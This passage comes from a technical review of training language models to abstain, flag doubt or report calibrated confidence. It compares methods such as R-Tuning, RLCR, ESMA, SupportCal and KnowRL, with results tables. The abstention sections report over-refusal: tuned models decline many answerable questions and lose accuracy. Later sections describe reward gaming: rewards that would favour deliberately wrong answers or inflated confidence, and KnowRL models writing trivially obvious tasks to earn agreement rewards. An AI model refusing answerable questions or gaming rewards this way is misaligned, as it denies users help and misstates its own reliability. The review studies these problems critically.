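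An and Xu credit reinforcement learning for part of this because GRPO-SE beat semantic-entropy tuning on every unfamiliar dataset with the same training data. But the response format also changed. After semantic-entropy tuning, any refusal comes before the model has written an answer, whereas with GRPO-SE and FiSCoRe the model writes an answer first and then evaluates it.

Prompting alone also did surprisingly well. An and Xu showed the models, without further training, a few examples of answers followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". On ParaRel, this gave Qwen an overall F1 of 80.2, compared with 76.6 after FiSCoRe. On TriviaQA, it gave Llama 55.0, higher than all three supervised methods but lower than FiSCoRe's 70.8.

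### Degrees of knowledge

A model that gets a question right four times in five is in a different position from one that never does. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses this difference to weight the training. The base version of Llama 3.2-3B answers each question five times, with a different set of three worked examples before the question each time. The wording of the question stays the same. A larger model, Gemma-3 12B, compares the answers with the key, and the share that are right becomes the knowledge score. During fine-tuning, each example counts in proportion to

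weight = (5 × knowledge score + 1) ÷ 6.

A question that the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one that it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. For the second kind, the target is the right answer followed by a marker that means "I don't know". Like R-Tuning, the method needs the true answers and doesn't measure inconsistency directly, although a score between 0 and 1 usually means that the answers varied.

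The researchers compared it with the version of R-Tuning that keeps the answer and adds a flag. The table shows the percentage of right answers and of wrong answers that each model flagged on general, medical and science questions. The last column is the AUROC that these shares imply, which for a yes-or-no flag is half of (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged).

| Test set | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Implied AUROC |
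|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 50.2 | 89.5 | 0.70 |
| HaluEval | Knowledge-weighted | 11.4 | 56.1 | 0.72 |
| MedQA | R-Tuning | 75.3 | 89.6 | 0.57 |
| MedQA | Knowledge-weighted | 21.6 | 51.1 | 0.65 |
| SciQ | R-Tuning | 44.4 | 73.7 | 0.65 |
| SciQ | Knowledge-weighted | 3.7 | 22.2 | 0.59 |

The knowledge-weighted model flags far fewer right answers than R-Tuning, but it also misses many more wrong ones. On SciQ, it failed to flag nearly four in five wrong answers. Judging by the implied AUROC, it separates right answers from wrong ones better than R-Tuning on two of the three datasets and worse on the third, so much of the difference comes from how readily the model flags an answer.

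Most of the drop in unnecessary flags occurred even when every example had the same weight. The share of right answers flagged was then 22.3% on HaluEval, 41.8% on MedQA and 8.0% on SciQ, well below R-Tuning's figures. The likely reason is that this method has a stricter rule for what counts as unknown. It requires five wrong answers out of five, whereas R-Tuning normally labels a question unknown after one.

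Flags also reduce accuracy only slightly when the model still shows its answer. The model with plain fine-tuning answered 31.0% of HaluEval questions correctly, and the knowledge-weighted model answered 29.8% correctly, counting flagged answers. When the researchers trained the model to give only the marker on unknown questions, its accuracy fell to 21.2%. On MedQA it fell to 7.5%, compared with 18.5% for the version that answers first.

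Tests on other datasets cast doubt on an earlier success reported for R-Tuning. Zhang and colleagues report that it made LLaMA-7B refuse 95% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, but they didn't test the answerable ones. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* tested both kinds, and both of its models flagged the answerable questions more often. The R-Tuning model flagged 87% of the answerable questions and 78% of the unanswerable ones, while the knowledge-weighted model flagged 42% and 16%. This makes some sense, because the models had learned to flag facts they couldn't recall reliably, and many SelfAware questions don't require recalling a fact.

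### Uncertain claims in longer answers

A longer answer usually mixes facts a model has learned with facts it hasn't, so refusing the whole question would also withhold the facts it has learned. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes UNIT, a method that works on individual claims. It starts from human-written answers, which can contain details the model never learned, and splits each one into separate factual claims.

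UNIT finds the unfamiliar claims by using the model's likely alternatives for each word. It divides the total probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the total for all those that make the same type of claim, including contradictory ones. Suppose an answer gives a city's population as two million, and the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to wordings that mean two million, 0.3 to three million, and 0.1 to changing the subject to museums. The ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67. A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of the ratios for all its words. The quarter of claims with the highest uncertainty count as unfamiliar.

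One version of the method, UNITcut, removes the unfamiliar claims before fine-tuning. The other, UNITref, keeps them and ends the answer with a list of the claims the model is not sure about. Neither needs an answer key, but both assume the human-written answers are right.

Wu and colleagues tested UNITcut by asking models for biographies and for descriptions of obscure entities, then checking each claim. They varied the training data in 16 ways across two models, and removing unfamiliar claims made the answers more truthful every time. When they removed such claims from the full LFRQA dataset, a set of detailed expert answers, the share of true claims in Llama-3.1-8B's biographies rose from 50.2% to 70.5%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B improved less, from 49.6% to 54.4%.

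Llama's answers also became less informative in every setting, as rated by GPT-4o, which was instructed to ignore whether they were true. In biographies, Llama's informativeness score against a fixed comparison model fell from 15.6% to 10.0%. Qwen's answers became more informative in 11 of 16 comparisons, so a loss of detail isn't inevitable.

These results support the idea that training a model on facts it lacks teaches it to make things up. They are weaker evidence on whether it can recognise gaps in its knowledge, since UNITcut mostly teaches the model to leave things out. UNITref is closer to what a user would want, and Wu and colleagues report that it preserves informative detail while signalling uncertainty.

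### Caution and lost answers

The more harm a wrong answer does, the more right answers a user should be willing to lose to avoid it. Suppose a right answer scores one point, an abstention scores zero, and a wrong answer carries a penalty. On ParaRel, where An and Xu trained their models, semantic-entropy tuning reduced Llama's right answers by 2.9 percentage points and its wrong answers by at least 28, so it raises the score if the penalty is more than about a tenth of a point. On TriviaQA, the same model breaks even only if the penalty is at least 1.4 points, even on the most generous assumption. With FiSCoRe, the break-even penalty on TriviaQA is no more than about 0.55 points.

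A wrong answer to a medical or legal question may well deserve a penalty of more than 1.4 points. But if a system refuses most of the questions it could answer, a simple alternative is to send every question to a person. Training a model to refuse is worthwhile only if it mainly refuses questions it would get wrong.

Recent evidence suggests that training a model to abstain often lowers its accuracy on answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that can draw on retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge, including two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned with Trust-Align to abstain. The 3-billion-parameter model's correct abstention rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, correct abstention rose from 57.0% to 89.7% and accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%.

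The untuned 3-billion-parameter model got 43.2% right on the answerable questions that the tuned one refused, compared with 49.1% overall. For the larger model, the figures were 52.4% and 57.9%. The refused questions were therefore only slightly harder than average. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such fine-tuning shifts the balance between answering and abstaining without improving the trade-off. The paper cautions that it tested how the methods carry over to a new setting, not how they perform on the task they were designed for.

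Letting the model answer first and then flag its doubts avoids part of the loss, since a user can still read and check a flagged answer. It doesn't make the doubts more accurate, and a yes-or-no flag can't distinguish an answer that is 45% likely to be right from one that is 5% likely.

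## Is it better to train the model's confidence directly?

A model that gives each answer a probability lets the user decide afterwards which answers to rely on. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). That cut-off is 58% for a penalty of 1.4 points and 9% for a penalty of 0.1. Training a model to say "I don't know" sets the same cut-off for every user.

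Training confidence directly works well when someone has graded the model's answers and the new questions resemble the graded ones. It still helps on less familiar questions, but there the confidence seems to follow the consistency of the model's answers more closely than their accuracy.

### Learning from graded answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried two versions of the idea at Anthropic. In one, the model proposes an answer and then gives the probability that it is true. In the other, they trained the model to predict, before proposing an answer, whether it knows the answer. The trained models predicted this well and partly generalized to new kinds of task, but their confidence was poorly calibrated on those tasks.

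Grading answers costs money, so it matters how many the training needs. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models answer questions from 16 benchmarks. They marked each answer right or wrong, then fine-tuned the models to predict the mark from the question and the answer. Training on about 1,000 graded answers beat methods that need no training, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Examples beyond about 5,000 added little.

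Calibration and discrimination didn't always improve together. Kapoor and colleagues added a training term that kept the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's. It cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. Nearly all of the gain was in the level of the confidence.

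People seem to use a model's confidence figures. In a preliminary study by Kapoor and colleagues, 181 participants took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B. They tended to follow the model more when its trained confidence was high, and they generally ignored figures drawn at random. The weakest participants benefited most, and average accuracy changed less.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

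The models that Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned only judge answers that the original model writes. Reinforcement learning can train a single model to do both, as long as the average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the probability that the answer is correct. Scoring rules with this property, such as the Brier score, are called proper.

Suppose that an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model states a confidence of q. Its average Brier score will be

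0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q².

A lower Brier score is better. If a model has a 0.7 chance of being right, its average score is 0.21 when it states 0.7, 0.25 when it states 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 when it claims certainty. In general, a model that states confidence q and has a chance p of being right gets an average score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what the model states, and it is zero when q equals p.

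Squaring the distance between the confidence and the outcome is essential. If the penalty were just the distance, a model that is right 70% of the time would get an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting a confidence of 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

A reward based on the Brier score alone has a serious flaw, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by also rewarding correctness. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

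reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With honest confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². A model choosing between an answer with a 60% chance and one with a 30% chance therefore expects 0.36 from the first and 0.09 from the second. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, so the model always does best by giving its most likely answer.

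Other proper rules can fail this test. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty for confident errors. If it replaced the Brier score in the formula, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported honestly, would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model would do better to be wrong on purpose unless its best answer had at least about a 65% chance of being correct. The guarantee that Damani and colleagues prove therefore covers only rules with a bounded penalty.

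RLCR can also learn from questions where every response in the group is wrong, which ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO can't do. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. Their rewards are −0.81, −0.49, −0.16 and −0.01, which average about −0.37, so training makes the first two responses less probable and the last two more probable. The model learns to be less sure of the wrong answer, although it doesn't learn the right one. This works even if all four answers are the same, so RLCR can train on the consistent errors that a search for inconsistent answers misses.

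### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. For each question, the researchers removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs and gave the model eight paragraphs in total. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, and with a second model trained to predict when the ordinarily trained model is right. The last three columns are averages over six datasets not used in training, including trivia, mathematics and science.

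| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA calibration error | Other accuracy | Other AUROC | Other calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary, with second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

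After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence seems to have been close to 100% on almost every question. Its calibration error on HotpotQA equals its error rate, 0.37, and its AUROC is at chance. RLCR removed most of this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The reward reduced calibration error more than the instructions did. Prompting the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that reasoning.

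The calibration error of 0.03 makes the result look better than it is. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA questions right and stated 62% confidence on every one would have a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.24, and RLCR's Brier score was 0.21. The probabilities the ordinary model assigned to the words of its answers were badly overconfident, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (AUROC 0.72) than RLCR's stated confidence did. In this version of HotpotQA, much of the uncertainty comes from missing paragraphs, which a model can detect from the text it is given.

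The results on the other datasets are better evidence of a general skill, because trivia questions come with no paragraphs to check and RLCR's advantage in AUROC was larger on the unfamiliar datasets than on HotpotQA. But an average calibration error of 0.21 is still high. Training on mathematics problems transferred less well. RLCR's calibration error on mathematics was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, but its AUROC on other subjects was 0.60.

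Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidence was coherent when its answers varied. They sampled several responses to a question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Since only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they were often higher. For example, a model might assign 70% confidence to one date in one response and 60% to a different date in the next. RLCR reduced these contradictions but didn't eliminate them.

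### What the trained confidence follows

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated what models pick up when they learn to predict their own accuracy. They used ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.2-3B, and multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. With a fixed list of options, they could calculate two quantities exactly. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it assigns to the right option. Its output consistency is

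1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ ln(number of options),

which is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one.

A model can answer a question consistently and still be almost always wrong. If it gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, its consistency is 0.79 whichever option is right. Its accuracy is 0.94 if the favoured option is right and 0.02 if it is wrong.

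Yax and colleagues trained a probe on each model's final hidden state, together with a small set of added parameters, to predict the original model's accuracy before it answered. They tested it on whole topics excluded from training. The trained copy could no longer answer questions, so it could be used only to predict the original's accuracy.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their true accuracy on the held-out topics. After training, the probe's prediction had a correlation of 0.73. Every model improved on every dataset, but as Yax and colleagues note, the two figures measure confidence differently, since the first uses a number the model wrote and the second uses a probe. The correlation of 0.04 shows that the written numbers were nearly useless for predicting accuracy, but the models may have contained more information about their accuracy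 than they could express in writing.

On held-out medical topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was about right for questions it reliably got right, but far too high for many that it reliably got wrong, even though the researchers had trained the model on graded answers. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess among four options, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

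In arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Yax and colleagues suspected this was because their arithmetic topics were so alike. The held-out problems fell between the training topics in difficulty, whereas no training topic was very similar to a medical topic such as ophthalmology.

They tested this explanation in two ways. First, they applied every trained model to all five test sets. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When models were trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency on every test set. Second, they measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the confidence was to consistency rather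 than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training than accuracy tracking. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, it could still predict consistency but largely lost its ability to track accuracy. Predicting consistency therefore seems to be the easier skill, and it is the one that generalises.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its own consistent errors, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. This seems too pessimistic given the results from Tan and colleagues, in which models caught some consistent errors when asked whether their own finished answers were true. Judging a finished answer may be easier than predicting one. The experiment also covered only small models answering without step-by-step reasoning. Because each question had a single wording, it shows that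 confidence follows the spread of a model's probabilities, but not whether confidence follows inconsistency across paraphrases.

### Training a model to report whether it knows

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. Their main measure comes from psychology:

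d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for wrongly answered questions. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model scores 0 if its claims are unrelated to whether its answers are correct, and Park and colleagues call a score of about 1 moderate.

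The measure helps identify models that look self-aware only because they are usually right. Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the trivia questions correctly, and its claims about what it knew matched its performance 90.7% of the time. If it had claimed to know every answer, they would have matched 92.7% of the time. By Park and colleagues' figures, it claimed to know the answers to about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.68. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.95.

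Their training method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores each copy on both questions. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a claim that matches its performance. ESMA then moves the original model towards the noise in the high-scoring copies and starts again, without calculating how each parameter should change.

ESMA raised d′ for all five open models, from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know the answers to about 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, these figures rose to 71% and 31%. Its d′ of 1.02 was higher than any of the commercial models', although it had the advantage of training on the same trivia dataset.

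The reward favours claiming to know an answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, whether that chance is 55% or 95%. Park and colleagues also calculated a continuous confidence score from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". After training, its AUROC was about 0.75 for all three Qwen models, up from 0.60 for the 3-billion-parameter model, but the scores had moved towards 0 and 1. Since about 30% of the answers that Qwen2.5-3B claimed to know were wrong, scores near 1 would probably be overconfident. ESMA improves discrimination, but these scores would need rescaling before anyone could read them as probabilities.

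Park and colleagues ran several controls to test whether the models had learned more than how to respond to one prompt. In one, they asked only the trivia question and told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, an instruction it had never seen in training. The share of questions that Qwen2.5-3B appropriately answered or declined rose from 59.9% to 78.1%.

Another control used invented events, which no model could have seen before. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on question-and-answer pairs about these events, which raised its accuracy on such questions from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then applied ESMA using only ordinary trivia. On the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model draws on its own knowledge and doesn't just react to familiar names.

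This evidence is weaker than it looks. On the invented facts, the share of the model's claims that matched its performance fell from 53.9% to 49.0%, below the 51.1% it would have scored by always claiming to know the answer. The published figures together imply that the model claimed to know almost none of the answers, so the higher d′ would depend on very few "yes" responses.

### Agreement in place of graded answers

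All of this training needs an answer key. Agreement among a model's own answers would be easier to get as a label, but a proper scoring rule trains a model to predict whatever it is scored on. A model scored on agreement with its majority answer does best by reporting the agreement rate, which is too high whenever the model is consistently wrong. GPT-4, for example, would become about nine points overconfident on the birth dates it gave with full consistency in Jacomy and Borra's experiment.

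*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to train confidence directly. The procedure measures how much a model's answers to each question vary in meaning, uses this to sort the questions into five levels of confidence, and has a stronger model such as GPT-5 write responses with suitable hedging for each level. The original model is then fine-tuned on these responses. The confidence labels don't depend on whether the answers are correct, so if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the training response states it confidently.

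The model's assessment of its own answers is another possible label. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, found that pretrained models were well calibrated when they assessed their own predictions. Fine-tuning on those assessments taught the models to express uncertainty in words, and these expressions were also well calibrated, particularly for single-claim answers. This training teaches a model to express an assessment it can already make, so the stated confidence can only be as good as that assessment.

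*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes the label from an earlier version of the model. The further training that turns a pretrained base model into a chat model often makes it overconfident, while the base model tends to stay better calibrated. SupportCal divides the chat model's raw scores for the answer options by a single number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This changes neither the model's parameters nor the option it chooses. If the scores for four options are 4, 1, 0 and 0, the top option has a probability of 92% at a temperature of 1 and 67% at a temperature of 2.

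The method picks the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's on a set of ungraded questions. The two models often prefer different options, though, in a median of 28.9% of cases on the medical test MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. Fitting all of these questions equally can push the temperature so high that the chat model becomes underconfident. An earlier method, DACA, therefore drops every question on which the models disagree. SupportCal keeps them but gives them less weight:

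weight = (base model's probability for the chat model's choice ÷ its probability for its own favourite) × average of the same ratio in other base models.

If the base model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.5 and the chat model's choice 0.3, the first ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the ratio averages 0.5 in the other base models, the question counts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of an ordinary one.

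The table shows calibration error in percentage points, averaged over 12 models for MedMCQA and seven for MathQA. CAPE is an older method that shuffles the answer options and combines the model's predictions across the orders.

| Method | MedMCQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9 | 26.4 |
| CAPE | 18.0 | 7.5 |
| DACA | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| SupportCal | 5.1 | 5.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the base model at all, and the weighting adds one or two points. Of these methods, CAPE comes closest to measuring paraphrase inconsistency, because it checks how the model responds when a question's form changes. It beat SupportCal on three of the seven MathQA models but only one of the 12 MedMCQA models.

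SupportCal shows that much of a chat model's overconfidence can be removed without graded answers or retraining. The method needs a fixed list of options and a matching base model. Luo and colleagues report no measure of discrimination. A single temperature also cannot target the consistent errors. If the base model makes the same confident mistake as the chat model, the method treats their agreement as support.

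Inconsistency is therefore a poor replacement for graded answers but could reduce how many a developer needs. Grading 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate how often the model is right at each level of agreement, and the developer could then use those rates as labels for a much larger ungraded set. Fully consistent answers would get a label of perhaps 90% instead of 100%. But the labels wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones among those that are fully consistent, since all of these would get the same label. Kapoor and colleagues found that confidence based on ten sampled answers could be well calibrated on the exam benchmark MMLU but separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly.

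### Self-monitoring or topic difficulty

A model could learn to give good confidence figures without monitoring itself. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to someone who speaks only English but has a record of how often a friend makes mistakes in each foreign language. That person can predict the friend's errors just by recognising which language the friend is speaking.

To see how far this explains their results, they replaced the models' answers in the training data with incorrect ones but kept the original marks. The model could then learn which questions tend to be answered incorrectly, but not what a wrong answer looks like. It still did about as well as a probe on an unmodified model, though clearly worse than a model trained on the real answers. Recognizing difficult topics therefore accounts for part of the skill, and judging the particular answer adds to it.

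Judging an answer doesn't require self-knowledge either. After training, Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. If the skill depended on a model's access to its own internal state, LLaMA-2 should have had the advantage. A model with more knowledge is apparently better at spotting wrong answers, whichever model wrote them.

The consistency signal Yax and colleagues found is a better candidate for self-monitoring than accuracy tracking is, since it concerns the model's own probabilities and carries over to new subjects. They call it first-person metacognition and compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has watched the model answer similar questions. But most models probably answer obscure questions inconsistently, so an observer might be able to predict consistency too. Testing whether one model can predict another's consistency as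 well as its own would help settle this.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran comparisons of this sort for behaviour, such as whether a model gives in to pushback or breaks a policy. Twelve models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations after seeing the exact test items. The average correlation between their predictions and what they actually did was 0.24. It was 0.28 when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, and 0.35 when the prediction was the average of what other models predicted about themselves.

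One of the nine evaluations measured capability, which is closer to confidence in answers. The models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, and a model's results correlated at 0.83 with the other models' average results, but at only 0.43 with its own predictions. When models find the same subjects hard, even an accurate forecast is weak evidence that a model has introspected.

Someone who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not care where a good confidence figure comes from. The source matters more for finding unknown unknowns, which depend on what a particular model does not know. Learned topic difficulty can also mislead when the subject or the model changes. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing their earlier behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues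 expect a similar problem if one model learns to answer and to judge its answers at the same time, because the correct labels would change during training. RLCR deals with this by grading the current model's answers at every step, which requires an answer key throughout training.

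## Can a model learn its limits by rewarding its own agreement?

In *KnowRL* (October 2025), Sahil Kale and Devendra Singh Dhami tried to do without an answer key by rewarding a model for agreeing with itself about which tasks it can do. Both models they trained improved on two tests of self-knowledge. But neither test measures calibration, and rewarding agreement can make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

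### The KnowRL loop

Kale and Dhami used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each training round runs the following steps twice, once for "feasible" tasks, which the model should be able to do, and once for "infeasible" ones.

1. A prompt shows the model three example tasks and asks it for new ones that it confidently believes are feasible (or infeasible). Repeating this 10 to 15 times produces about 50 to 60 tasks.
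2. Filters remove unsuitable tasks.
3. The model judges each remaining task eight times, reasoning before it answers "Feasible" or "Infeasible".
4. Each task earns a reward equal to the share of the eight judgements that match the majority.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model, using the tasks and their rewards.

The reward is the share of the eight judgements that give the more common answer, so six "Feasible" and two "Infeasible" earn 0.75. An even split earns 0.5, the lowest possible reward, and a unanimous verdict earns 1. The reward doesn't depend on whether the majority is right. Even a task the model wrote to be feasible earns the full reward if all eight judgements call it infeasible.

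As Kale and Dhami describe the update, it rewards the model for the task it writes, not for its judgements of that task. Training therefore encourages the model to write tasks on which its judgements will be unanimous, and the easiest way to do that is to write tasks that are obviously feasible or obviously infeasible.

Kale and Dhami saw signs of this when they checked the tasks during training. Some keywords and phrasings led to more agreement, and the models had started to write tasks that were too simple or too complicated. The researchers added three filters. The first removes tasks that share too much wording with earlier ones, as measured by ROUGE-L. The second removes tasks with words such as "image" or "video", because a text-only model easily recognises these tasks as infeasible. The third removes text to which the original model assigns a very low probability, which is often garbled.

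None of the filters checks whether a task is near the limit of what the model can do. In round 25, one of Llama's feasible tasks was to translate "The cat sat on the mat" into French. One of its infeasible tasks was to give the exact cause of the Permian–Triassic extinction, with irrefutable evidence, and one of Qwen's was to explain how best to extract social security numbers from customers' emails. Neither infeasible task is much like an unknown unknown, because nobody can do the first and a model should refuse the second whatever it knows.

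The method needs a little human work. The loop starts from 100 tasks that the model wrote, half feasible and half infeasible. The model attempted each feasible task three times, and graduate-level students checked the solutions. It also explained why it couldn't do the infeasible tasks, and the researchers checked those explanations by hand. In later rounds, the examples in the prompt also include the model's own high-agreement tasks, which nobody checks.

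### What the gains could mean

Kale and Dhami report relative gains of up to 28% in accuracy and 12% in F1 over the starting scores. The gains in percentage points are smaller.

| Model and test | Before | After 30 rounds | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, self-written tasks (accuracy) | 33.56 | 42.99 | 9.43 | 28% |
| Qwen, self-written tasks (accuracy) | 39.22 | 48.29 | 9.07 | 23% |
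| Llama, SelfAware (F1) | 56.12 | 63.10 | 6.98 | 12% |
| Qwen, SelfAware (F1) | 62.17 | 68.29 | 6.12 | 10% |

In the first test, the model writes feasible and infeasible tasks and then judges them, 250 times for each kind. Its accuracy is the share of judgements that match the kind of task it was trying to write. This measure is close to what the training rewards, and a model could raise its score by writing more obvious tasks, without learning anything about its limits. After training, both models scored below 50%, which is worse than random guessing if each judgement is a choice between two labels.

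SelfAware is a better test because the model doesn't write the questions, although word choice alone separates most of its answerable questions from its unanswerable ones. Kale and Dhami used 500 of each. If their F1 is for the unanswerable class, a model that called every question unanswerable would score 66.7, more than Llama's final score and only slightly less than Qwen's. A model that called a random 64% of the questions unanswerable would score about 56, and increasing that share to 86% would raise its score to about 63. Llama's whole gain could therefore come from calling more questions unanswerable. Kale and Dhami don't report the share of questions that each model called unanswerable, which would settle this.

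Most of the improvement came early. On self-written tasks, Llama made 61% of its gain in the first ten rounds and Qwen made 72%. Over the last five rounds, none of the four scores changed by more than 0.3 points. Kale and Dhami, who lacked the computing power to continue, suggest that the models may have reached a natural limit or may need a stronger training signal. Another possible explanation is that once nearly every verdict is unanimous, nearly every task earns a reward of 1, so training has little basis for favouring one task over another.

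Kale and Dhami list a temperature of 1 for writing tasks but 0 for judging them. At a temperature of 0, the eight judgements of a task would nearly always be identical. The listed value may be a mistake. If it is correct, there was hardly any disagreement for the reward to reduce, even at the start of training, and something else presumably caused the gains. Kale and Dhami compare their trained models only with the untrained ones. A control model trained with random rewards could help identify the cause, since *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites earlier findings that even spurious rewards can produce gains.

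They also don't measure calibration, which they treat as a separate problem from self-knowledge because a model with calibrated confidence may still give inconsistent judgements about its own knowledge. But a model can also be consistent and badly calibrated, and their reward makes this more likely. If a model judges a task feasible five times out of eight, the split is a rough sign of uncertainty. Training it to give the same verdict all eight times removes that sign, whether or not the model has become any better at the task.

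### How agreement can outrun accuracy

A simple calculation shows how this could happen with answers to questions. The numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment.

Suppose that a model gives three different answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In each round, training multiplies the weight of the majority answer by e, about 2.72, and then rescales the three so that they add up to 1. (This is the theoretical optimum when matching the majority earns a reward of 1 and the penalty for drifting from the previous round's model has a weight of 1.) After one round, the majority answer has a share of

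0.5e ÷ (0.5e + 0.3 + 0.2) = 1.36 ÷ 1.86 = 0.73.

Suppose the model is trained on many questions like this, and its majority answer is right for 60% of them. The reward doesn't depend on the right answers, so training doesn't change this figure.

| Rounds of training | Agreement | Majority answers that are right | Agreement minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| 1 | 73% | 60% | +13 points |
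| 2 | 88% | 60% | +28 points |
| 3 | 95% | 60% | +35 points |

If the model's confidence is measured by how often its answers agree, training takes it from slightly underconfident to extremely overconfident. It is perfectly calibrated at one point during the first round, so a small amount of this training could help a model whose answers vary more than they should. But the reward keeps rising after that point, so knowing when to stop requires an answer key.

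Accuracy can also seem to improve. Suppose the second most common answer is right whenever the most common one is wrong. A single sampled answer is then right 42% of the time before training and 58% after three rounds. The model is only giving its most common answer more often, without having learned any new facts, so its accuracy can't rise above 60%.

Agreement also becomes less useful for telling questions apart. If the majority answer to another question starts with a share of 0.9, its share is 0.99 after three rounds, and the gap between the two questions shrinks from 40 points to 4. Their order is still the same, but an evaluator who draws ten answers to the first question will now get the same answer all ten times in about 60% of cases, so the two questions are hard to distinguish.

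Taking more votes makes the majority more stable but doesn't correct it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers. If each of m votes is right with probability 0.5 − g, the chance that the majority is wrong is at least

1 − e^(−2mg²).

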